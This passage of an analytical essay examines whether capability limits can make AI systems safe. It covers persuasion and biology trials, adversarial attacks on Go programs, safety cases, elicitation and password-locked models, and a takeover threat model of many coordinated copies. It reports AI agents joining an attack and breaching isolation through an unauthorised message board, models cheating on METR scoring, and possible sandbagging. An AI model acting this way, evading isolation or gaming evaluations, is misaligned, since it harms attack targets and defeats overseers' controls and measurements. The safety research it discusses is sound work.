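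AI also reached expert level early in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is stronger evidence of persuasion than a change in stated opinion because the listener gives up money.

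These comparison groups are highly skilled, so the result is a spike by almost any standard, in systems that still failed at tasks most adults find easy. The result also bears on Karnofsky's persuasion tripwire. If an AI is more effective than a professional and each conversation costs less, it must achieve more per dollar. But that calculation leaves out the cost of getting people to listen. Participants in an experiment have agreed to take part, while voters can ignore a message or close the window. An AI that persuades willing listeners might therefore still not transform an election campaign.

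In biology, however, the best experiment found no higher completion rate among novices who had AI help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted a series of practical tasks that together represented a demanding virology procedure. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

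Only about nine people in the whole trial succeeded, so the difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse, and the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

The trial made the comparison that matters for CB-1, between similar people with and without AI, and measured their hands-on skill. Language models had already performed strongly on written biology tests by then, but that evidently didn't give novices comparable practical skill. In this domain, a model could therefore look expert some time before it became much use to an inexperienced attacker.

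That gap may have closed. The participants used models from mid-2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026, and Anthropic now believes that its best model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Such attackers already have trained staff and equipment, so they may benefit from a model's knowledge long before a novice does. Even a well-designed trial with novices can't measure that benefit.

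## How strengths, weaknesses and many copies combine

The AI models in the biology trial knew a lot of biology, but the novices who used them were no more likely to finish the laboratory work. A weakness in one part of a project can apparently cancel strengths in the others. If this were generally true, a system with a serious enough weakness might be safe however strong its other abilities were. Safety researchers use the term "inability argument" for the claim that a system is safe because it lacks an ability that the harm requires.

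### Whether a weakness makes a system safe

Most harmful projects have several steps, and all of them have to succeed. Someone who wants to steal from a bank by computer has to find a flaw, break in, avoid the alarms, transfer the money and launder it. A system that was brilliant at the first four steps and hopeless at laundering would end up with money it couldn't spend. If the steps are independent and step $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the whole project succeeds with probability

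$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

This product can never be larger than its smallest factor. If one step is impossible, the whole project is impossible, however much the other steps improve.

Morris and colleagues used similar reasoning to suggest that a very jagged system might stay dependent on people because it could not carry out plans across several domains by itself. The extra human oversight would "arguably" make it less likely to act outside human control.

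The argument covers only a system that acts alone. A person who wants the harm to happen can supply the missing step. For example, a gang that already launders money needs the system only for the hacking. A system might also get help from people who don't know the purpose of their work, such as freelancers who each do one innocent-looking job. AI has already outdone professional canvassers at persuading strangers to give money. Depending on people makes a system safer only if those people understand the plan and can refuse to take part.

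The main objection to inability arguments is that a strength can take the place of a missing skill. Deep Blue, for example, made up for its lack of a grandmaster's intuition by examining about 200 million positions a second. Finding a good move was a necessary step, but there were two ways to do it. If one method works with probability $a$ and another, independent one with probability $b$, the chance that at least one works is

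$$1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

With $a$ at 5% and $b$ at 90%, the result is 90.5%, so the weakness hardly matters. The averages that *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* applied to GPT-5 have two extremes: a pure bottleneck, where only the lowest score counts, and perfect substitution, where only the highest does.

People who list the steps of a harmful project tend to list the steps a person would take, so they may treat a skill as necessary when the project needs only its results. Scientists, for instance, need good judgement about which ideas to pursue because they have time to test only a few. A system with poor judgement could test all of them if each test took a second on a computer, but not if each took a month in a laboratory. Brute force works best when attempts take little time or money and successes are easy to recognise. Breaking into software often meets both conditions, while laundering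 money meets neither.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

In the board game Go, researchers found a serious weakness in an AI system's strongest ability. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. The system, KataGo, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download, and it learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move it explores possible continuations, with the amount of exploration measured in "visits". At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

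Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the network's internal values. Because KataGo wasn't learning, the adversary learned to beat this particular opponent and didn't have to become good at Go.

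The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The team blocked that trick and trained a new adversary, which found a better one. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then enclosed and captured the whole ring. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

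Human amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so no single scale of playing strength can rank all of them. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

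In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start a small share of its practice games. By May 2023, a new version of KataGo had lost none of 50 games to the adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved versions, and it won 47% of 400 games, again with a ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against each. The first was the extra practice with ring positions that KataGo had by then received. For the second, the team put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the flaw came from the network type.

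| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, network of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

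The adversary in the top row used a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. All the others captured rings. The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work on the research institute FAR.AI's website. The one that won 81% at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But every defended program lost often to some attack that a human novice could learn to avoid, and some of these attacks took about 5% of the computing power used to train the defender.

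A later design looks more promising. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) alternated the two types of network within one program so that it would recognise both small patterns and board-wide ones. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack's chance of success fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, those games contain a known attack, and Tseng and colleagues found that known attacks are easy to defend against. A new adversary trained against the new design would be a harder test.

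KataGo's blind spot did not make it weaker against ordinary opponents. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before. A system can therefore have a serious weakness in the domain where it is dangerous and still win almost every contest there.

The Go researchers practised against a copy of their opponent that never changed, and they could lose without consequence. Those conditions would be hard to arrange for anyone trying to find such a flaw in an AI that was already causing harm. They are easier for an attacker to arrange when an AI is used as a safeguard, because anyone who can obtain a copy of a program that screens prescriptions or network traffic can practise against it for as long as they like. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but Tseng and colleagues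 considered Go a favourable case for the defence, because the rules allow only a limited set of moves and KataGo is so far above human players.

### Five steps and a hundred attempts

A system with a serious weakness can also make up for it by trying many times. Suppose a project has five independent steps. The system succeeds at each of the first four 95% of the time and at the last 5% of the time. A single attempt at the whole project succeeds with probability

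$$0.95^4 \times 0.05 \approx 0.041$$

That is about 4%. The weak step accounts for nearly all of the failures, and perfecting the other four would raise the figure only to 5%. An evaluator who watched ten attempts would most likely see ten failures. But if the system makes a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.041)^{100} \approx 0.98$$

The weakness still makes the project 25 times as expensive as it would be if every attempt worked. That could deter an attacker who must buy equipment or risk arrest for each attempt, but it matters little to one who can start another copy of a program for a few dollars.

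If the developer instead improves the weak step to 90%, a single attempt succeeds about 73% of the time. The change is abrupt because the other four steps had long been reliable. Morris and colleagues expect something similar in the labour market, where jagged systems mostly work alongside people, but smoother ones might rapidly replace workers once the systems are cheap enough.

The attacker may not have to repeat the whole project. If the system can tell when the last step has failed, and failing does no damage, it can repeat that step alone. If each try has a 5% chance of success, 45 tries give a 90% chance that at least one works, which is as good as raising the system's success rate on that step to 90%.

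These results depend on the attempts being independent, and attempts by the same system often aren't, as GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks show. Suppose the 5% means that the system always succeeds against one bank in twenty, because that bank has a flaw it can use, and never succeeds against the others. A hundred attempts on one randomly chosen bank would then have the same 5% chance of success as a single attempt. In an intermediate case, half of all banks are immune and each attempt on the others has about an 8% chance of success. A single attempt on a randomly chosen bank then succeeds about 4% of the time, but a hundred attempts on the same bank succeed at least once only about half the time.

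Identical copies don't solve this problem, because they have the same blind spots. The ring attack worked on several Go programs from different developers, so even separately built systems can share a flaw. An attacker's attempts are more independent if they target a hundred different banks, or if they use models with different strengths and weaknesses. Opus 5.5 and Astra, for example, often do well on different programming tasks.

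Defenders can also make repetition costly. Suppose they notice each failed attempt with probability $q$ and then shut the attacker out for good. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attacker continues until one side wins, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)q}$$

If each attempt has a 4.1% chance of success ($p$), an attacker who keeps trying until noticed succeeds 81% of the time when defenders notice one failure in a hundred, 30% when they notice one in ten, and 8% when they notice half. Nobody was monitoring the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, so the chance of a failure being noticed ($q$) was zero.

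A weakness in an AI's capabilities can therefore protect a target when repeated failures have serious consequences and defenders are alert. Those conditions depend on the defenders and the target, so the AI's capability profile can't show whether they hold.

### How quickly a weakness can disappear

An inability argument also has to stay true for as long as people use the system and its successors. When the ARC-AGI-3 test came out in March 2026, it showed one of the clearest weaknesses in AI. Each game has a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a few controls, and players aren't told what the controls do or how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, describes checks in which programs made random moves a million times and could not get past the introductory levels. The score depends on how many actions a player uses compared with people, so trying everything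 earns little credit. People could solve every game, but the best AI systems scored below 1%.

The results since then come from two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what information the model keeps from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

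| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | below 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The Standard column is the fairest measure of progress. The best score there rose from under 1% to nearly 63% in about six months. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) called that model's 30.2% a record on 24 July, and Astra doubled it within six weeks. With better memory, Astra scored 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% as if both came from the same harness.

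Memory made more difference than reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model works through a problem before it acts. Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% on the Standard harness at the highest setting.

OpenAI had already found this effect in Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its products, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra were consistent with this result. OpenAI also estimates that the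 average human tester would score 48%, so a score of 100% is well above typical human performance, even though people can solve every game.

Part of the model's apparent weakness therefore came from the software around it, and turning on two settings removed that part. An inability argument based on the official score would have failed as soon as a customer turned those settings on.

ARC Prize, which designed the test, had predicted that its main hurdle would remain even after AI could finish the games: AI would still need more actions than people. But on the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at its highest effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for finding the way, fighting and predicting patrols.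 Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

Not every weakness will disappear this quickly. Astra still did worse than ordinary people on spatial puzzles in the autumn, and robots still fail at most household tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* offers a partial explanation. Today's reasoning models can automate work where they have enough background knowledge and where answers can be checked exactly. This may be why AI has advanced faster in hacking than in practical biology. A computer can check in moments whether a program exploits a flaw, while a virology experiment takes days and can fail for reasons that are hard to identify.

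Developers can also train a model on many tasks like those in a test. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of its puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, used the puzzles' standard number code for colours even though nobody had given it the code. If something similar happened with ARC-AGI-3, the scores overstate how well models handle new situations. That would be little reassurance about safety, because a developer or a thief could train a model on a dangerous skill in the same way. Morris and colleagues also raise the possibility that jaggedness is temporary, because a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself whatever it was bad at.

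### Copies and speed

A system can exceed human limits even if each of its components stays within them on every ability. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could greatly surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a copied human brain running at ten thousand times normal speed, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer, in the way people are cleverer than other animals.

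A ceiling on a component's abilities is aimed at quality superintelligence, and it doesn't prevent anyone from building speed or collective superintelligence out of components that pass. Bostrom also argued that any one of the three could eventually create the others, since a fast enough mind or a large enough group could do the research needed to build a smarter mind. If he is right, a limit on quality alone might not hold for long.

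Speed and numbers have bottlenecks too. Suppose a fraction $f$ of a project can't go any faster, because cells have to grow or a supplier has to deliver, and AI does everything else $s$ times faster. The whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/s}$$

If a tenth of a project's time can't be shortened and AI does the rest a thousand times faster than people, the project goes only about 9.9 times faster. Such fixed delays give less protection against harm that people can do entirely by computer than against harm that requires a laboratory. Extra copies of an AI help most with work that can be divided into parts, such as searching a million files for flaws. A thousand mediocre chess players who vote on each move won't necessarily beat one grandmaster. If an AI checker misses a certain forgery, a thousand copies of it will miss it too.

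In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argued that numbers alone could make human-level AI extremely dangerous. The argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever trains the first human-level system will therefore already own enough hardware to run a huge number of copies. If training takes $C$ operations and each copy needs $r$ operations a second, the same computing power supports

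$$N = \frac{C}{rT}$$

copies for a time $T$. With $C$ at $10^{30}$, $r$ at $10^{14}$ and $T$ at one year, $N$ is about 317 million. Karnofsky arrived at several hundred million copies for about a year each, a workforce comparable to that of a very large country.

The copies could earn money, find flaws in software, recruit human allies and set up computers where nobody could easily switch them off. Karnofsky concludes that a population of this size, with human skills and a shared aim of taking power, would threaten civilisation even if no member could outwit a talented person.

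The argument's most doubtful assumption is that the copies share an aim. Copies of a well-behaved model would presumably behave well, and their number alone wouldn't make them dangerous. But copies come from the same training, so if one has a harmful tendency, others probably have it too. Human conspiracies, by contrast, grow slowly because each recruit might refuse or talk. The argument also assumes that the copies can keep running once people are alarmed. At first, people own the data centres, power stations and chip factories, so the danger depends on how soon someone notices the copies.

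Groups of AI agents are already large by the standards of most organisations. Anthropic has run roughly 30,000 agents at once. AI agents took 11 days to port Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code. In its August 2026 investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, METR counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack.

These figures don't measure how much each agent could do, and 30,000 agents are not equivalent to 30,000 employees. METR's count does give some evidence about shared aims. About 500 agents did not join in, so the group didn't act in unison. Even so, recruiting 700 human burglars in three days would have been very difficult.

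### Keeping the whole system useful and within limits

Copying a cognitive emulation and running it faster are also the most obvious ways to make it more useful than an extra employee. The dilemma over premise 5 therefore remains, since the same changes that make the components useful also take the whole system outside human experience. Tests of a single component can't show that the whole system is safe, because the danger comes from how people combine the components.

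Supporters of cognitive emulation can reply that a developer can limit the number of copies, their speed and their communication as well as their abilities. Counting running copies or capping their speed is much easier than showing that a model has no hidden skill. These limits also affect the calculations above, because fewer copies make fewer attempts and slower ones give people more time to notice failures. If the copies can't exchange messages freely, one can't pass on what it has learned, and it is harder for them to combine their strengths or agree on a plan.

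An AI system can probably be capable enough to be useful without being uncontrollable. People already manage companies with thousands of employees, so five hundred copies working at human speed wouldn't be an unfamiliar number to manage. But the copies would work all night and share the same blind spots, and none would resign in protest. Someone would have to replace the checks that human staff provide, most simply by reviewing what the copies do.

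The need for human review limits the gain. Suppose a copy working at human speed takes 50 significant actions a day and a reviewer can check 200. One reviewer can then supervise four copies. If the developer runs the copies ten times faster, each takes 500 actions a day and needs two and a half reviewers. At either speed, each reviewer can approve only as much work as four people would do. A laboratory that turned all 100 of its researchers into reviewers could therefore do the work of 400. That would be a great improvement for most laboratories, but far less than the vast acceleration Conjecture wanted. Checking only a sample of actions would raise the output but let some harmful ones through. Automatic checkers would also raise it, but they might have blind spots that the copies could learn to exploit.

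The limits also have to work in practice, and a ban on communication between copies is effective only if the barriers between them hold. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Testing a single copy would not have revealed the problem.

A limit on the number or speed of copies also depends on the operator enforcing it. A company under pressure from a competitor could quickly relax the limit without changing the model. Someone who stole the model could ignore the limit and run as many copies as the available computers allowed.

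## Showing by tests that a component stays within limits

A limit on a component's abilities is harder to check than a limit on its speed or on how many copies of it run, because testers see only what it does in their tests. A model that breaks into a test network clearly has the skill to do so, but one that fails may either lack the skill or have been given too little time, the wrong tools or a badly worded request.

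*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does a task well when asked in a particular way, and possesses it if some reasonable request would get it to do the task well. A reasonable request can't supply the skill itself, so it could ask the model to translate French words like a professional but couldn't include a French dictionary. Testers can show that a model possesses a capability by finding one request that works, but to show that it doesn't, they have to rule out every reasonable request they haven't tried.

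OpenAI could therefore conclude that Astra was dangerous once assessors saw it compromise a well-protected browser, but no equally simple observation could have shown that it was safe. Researchers call the effort to bring out a model's best performance elicitation. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, a statement about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

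### The inability argument step by step

In other dangerous industries, companies often have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted it to AI and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. They compared the AI to a robber who might steal a diamond:

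- **Inability:** the robber is an infant.
- **Control:** the robber is in jail.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber does not steal.
- **Deference:** the head of the security company says that the diamond is safe.

A capability ceiling depends on the argument from inability. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a detailed version for cyberattacks. Put together, the two papers give an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

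1. Experts have listed the realistic ways in which the system, or someone using it, could cause the harm.
2. Each of these ways requires a capability that the experts can name.
3. A system with that capability would also succeed at certain harmless test tasks, called proxy tasks.
4. The system fails the proxy tasks even when testers do all they can to bring out its best performance.
5. It fails by such a wide margin that no likely improvement will close the gap while people are using it.
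6. Therefore the system can't cause the harm, even without safeguards.

In Goemans and colleagues' example, the harm is that a person without technical training finds and exploits flaws in critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The capability is raising that person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. If the AI system does worse than an apprentice on these exercises, that counts in the template as evidence that it can't raise an untrained person to apprentice level.

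Users of the template must also write down what each step assumes and how it could fail. Critics can then challenge a particular step instead of arguing about whether a model seems safe.

The first premise needs a complete list of attacks. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest attacks, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. They think a system that can't help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That inference is much less safe for jagged systems than for people. A person who can't pick a padlock probably can't open a bank vault, but a jagged system that fails at the easy attacks may still succeed at difficult ones, so testers have to try both.

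Any list of attacks will be incomplete. Governments keep some methods secret, so Goemans and colleagues recommend working with national security agencies. They accept that nobody may be able to foresee entirely new kinds of attack, and for these they rely on the developer to watch for trouble, revise the safety case and take the system offline in an emergency. That part of the case depends on the developer's response rather than on the system being unable to cause harm, so it could fail if the harm happened faster than anyone could react, or if the developer was reluctant to withdraw a profitable product.

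Proxy tasks can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Clymer and colleagues give the example of answering more than half of a set of questions about developing biological weapons. The biology trial with novices suggests that a model could pass such a written test and still be little help in a laboratory, which would be a false alarm. Another of their examples is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to test whether an AI could earn money and survive on the internet. A model that failed because it couldn't get past the website's bot check might still earn money elsewhere. This error is the dangerous one because it makes a capable system look incapable.

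Developers also have a reason to choose bad proxies. Goemans and colleagues point out that a company that wants to release a model may prefer tasks that the model does badly. They also warn that separate scores for finding flaws and exploiting them may not show what a system can do when it combines the two skills. Even a good set of tasks needs a human score for comparison, and volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real attackers.

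All five premises have to hold. If each has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. If any premise is false, the argument gives no good reason to think the harm won't happen, although it still might not. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability that a system causes a catastrophe. Goemans and colleagues decline to set a figure for cyber risk because they don't think anyone can yet measure such probabilities reliably.

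Inability arguments also stop working as AI improves. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) used an inability argument to sketch a safety case for the models of its time. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with such arguments and later turn to arguments from control and trustworthiness. They thought an AI that could automate half of all mental work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. Cognitive emulation faces this difficulty in trying to be both useful and limited.

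### What 300 failures show

Suppose that testers give a model 300 independent tasks and it fails them all. Its true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is $p$, the chance of 300 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The bound is therefore about 1%. For a large number of trials $n$ without a success, $3/n$ is a good approximation.

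A model with a 1% success rate, the highest the bound allows, would succeed about 100 times in 10,000 uses. A model with a 0.23% success rate has an even chance of failing all 300 tasks, but it would still succeed about 23 times in 10,000 uses. To lower the bound to one expected success in 10,000 uses, testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

Many tests of dangerous capabilities are far too slow and expensive to repeat many times. The UK AI Security Institute usually reports five or ten attempts at its 32-step attack on a simulated company network. If a model failed all five attempts, the upper bound on its success rate would be 45%.

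Repeating the same tasks helps less than testing new ones. Suppose the 300 trials are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the model either always succeeds at a task or always fails. The nine repeats of each task then add no information, and the bound is 9.5%, the same as for 30 trials. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks partly followed this pattern.

Testing a model against a limit set at human performance takes fewer trials than testing it against a limit of zero. If professional testers break into 10% of a set of networks, a model that fails 29 times in a row can be said, with 95% confidence, to have a success rate below 10%. This treats the professionals' 10% as exact, but that figure is also an estimate from a limited number of people and attempts.

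A jagged system needs a limit on every danger-relevant ability, and each limit could be wrong. If a certificate covers 20 abilities and each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 64%. Testers can bring the overall chance back to 5% by allowing only a 0.25% chance of error for each ability. To show that the success rate on an ability is below 1%, they then need about 600 straight failures instead of 300. Covering many abilities therefore adds a moderate amount of testing for each one, provided testers know which abilities to cover.

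All these bounds apply only to tasks like the ones tested. Suppose a model always gets into one type of network, which makes up one in 200 networks, and never gets into any other. A random sample of 300 networks has a 22% chance of missing that type. The testers would then report no successes, but an attacker who discovered the weakness could target only that type and succeed every time. In a related problem that Clymer and colleagues describe, users together may put far more effort into getting round safeguards than the evaluators did.

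### How much the first test misses

Statistical methods can't correct for tests that fail to bring out a model's abilities. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how much a finished model could still improve in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques such as giving a model tools, asking it to reason step by step, and having it produce many answers and choose the best.

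To compare gains on different tests, they asked how much more computing power the developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with $C$ operations does as well with a technique as a model trained with $C'$ operations does without it, then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
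|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Running the model as an agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |

In the last case, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) beat one with 175 billion at math word problems. Each gain applies only to particular tests. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate, but most of the techniques they studied gave a gain above 5.

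These figures are out of date because developers have since built tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models, so a first test already includes much of the benefit. The low cost still matters for safety limits, because many organisations that can't afford to train a leading model can afford to improve one. A model could therefore pass a test in January and exceed the limit in June because a customer found a better way to use it.

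Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do well at a task only when the request contained a password. Without it, they imitated a much weaker model. The team then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, mainly by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on chosen examples.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, even some the team had locked with different passwords. When the team had only poor examples but could recognise good answers, rewarding the model for good answers often worked too.

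These results support fine-tuning as a check on whether a failure is real, though it worked less well when the examples were often wrong or hard for the model to imitate. Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that it may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the examples. This seriously limits tests of a human-level ceiling, because the spikes testers most need to find are abilities that nobody can demonstrate. Clymer and colleagues add that a model may have its own way of doing a task, which training on human examples won't bring out.

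Models may also recognise that they are in a test, or underperform deliberately, and their scores would then understate what they can do.

In a newer study from the UK AI Security Institute, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models from 2025 and 2026 use far more tokens than usual. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write. The models could also submit up to 999 answers, and long histories were summarised so that they could keep working. The table shows how much scores rose, averaged over six models, when the token limit was raised from the usual level to the larger one.

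| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
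| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual test therefore missed a lot in some fields and almost nothing in others. The gains on the first two tests also differed greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

The results for cyberattacks are more worrying. All ten models that the institute tested on 71 capture-the-flag exercises were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On the 32-step network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been unable to go further and Mythos Preview already completed most of the steps.

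McFadyen and colleagues used a simple measure of whether a model has levelled off. If $y$ is the score at a given budget and the largest budget is $B$, the remaining growth is

$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

This gives the gain in percentage points for every tenfold increase in the budget. They called growth weak if $g$ was below 1, so the last doubling raised the score by less than about 0.3 points. A certificate could require weak growth, since a model still improving when the test stops has not reached its limit. Passing would not be conclusive, because another way of using the same tokens might work better. McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve.

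Models also gained more from trying again when they got feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, retrying added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they didn't. Hackers usually get this feedback, because they can see whether an attempt has worked. A test that allows one attempt and gives no feedback is therefore a poor guide to what a model could do for them.

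Newer models generally scored higher and solved harder tasks at the large budgets. If a developer keeps the same small budget from year to year, the test may miss more of what each new generation can do.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends small tests in which people help the model past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA or a server failure. An attacker would give the model the same help. Testers can do this for ten attempts but hardly for the 30,000 that a tight statistical bound requires. They therefore have to divide their money between many ordinary attempts, which show how often a model succeeds, and a few assisted ones, which show what it can do at its best.

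*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI could cause a global catastrophe, notes that gaps in testing create uncertainty about what a model can do but do not prove that it has a dangerous ability. Tests can also overstate ability if a model trained on similar questions. Anyone certifying a limit still has to reduce the uncertainty, and the gains measured so far vary too much for a standard correction.

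### When the yardstick runs out

Better elicitation can't show a model's limit if the test has no tasks hard enough. If a model succeeds at nearly all of METR's tasks, including the longest, there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls to 50%. METR ran into this problem in 2026, when it called time horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

Estimates of a model's time horizon can be very uncertain. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting these attempts as failures gives a lower estimate than counting them as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust.

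If a regulator had set a limit of 40 hours, Sol would have met it under one scoring method and exceeded it under the other two. The right method depends on the purpose of the test. An employer should count cheating as failure, because the work isn't done. For a safety limit the answer is less clear. A model that gets round the scoring system hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some skill at getting round controls, which may matter more. Reporting cheating separately would let readers see it, which they can't do from a single score.

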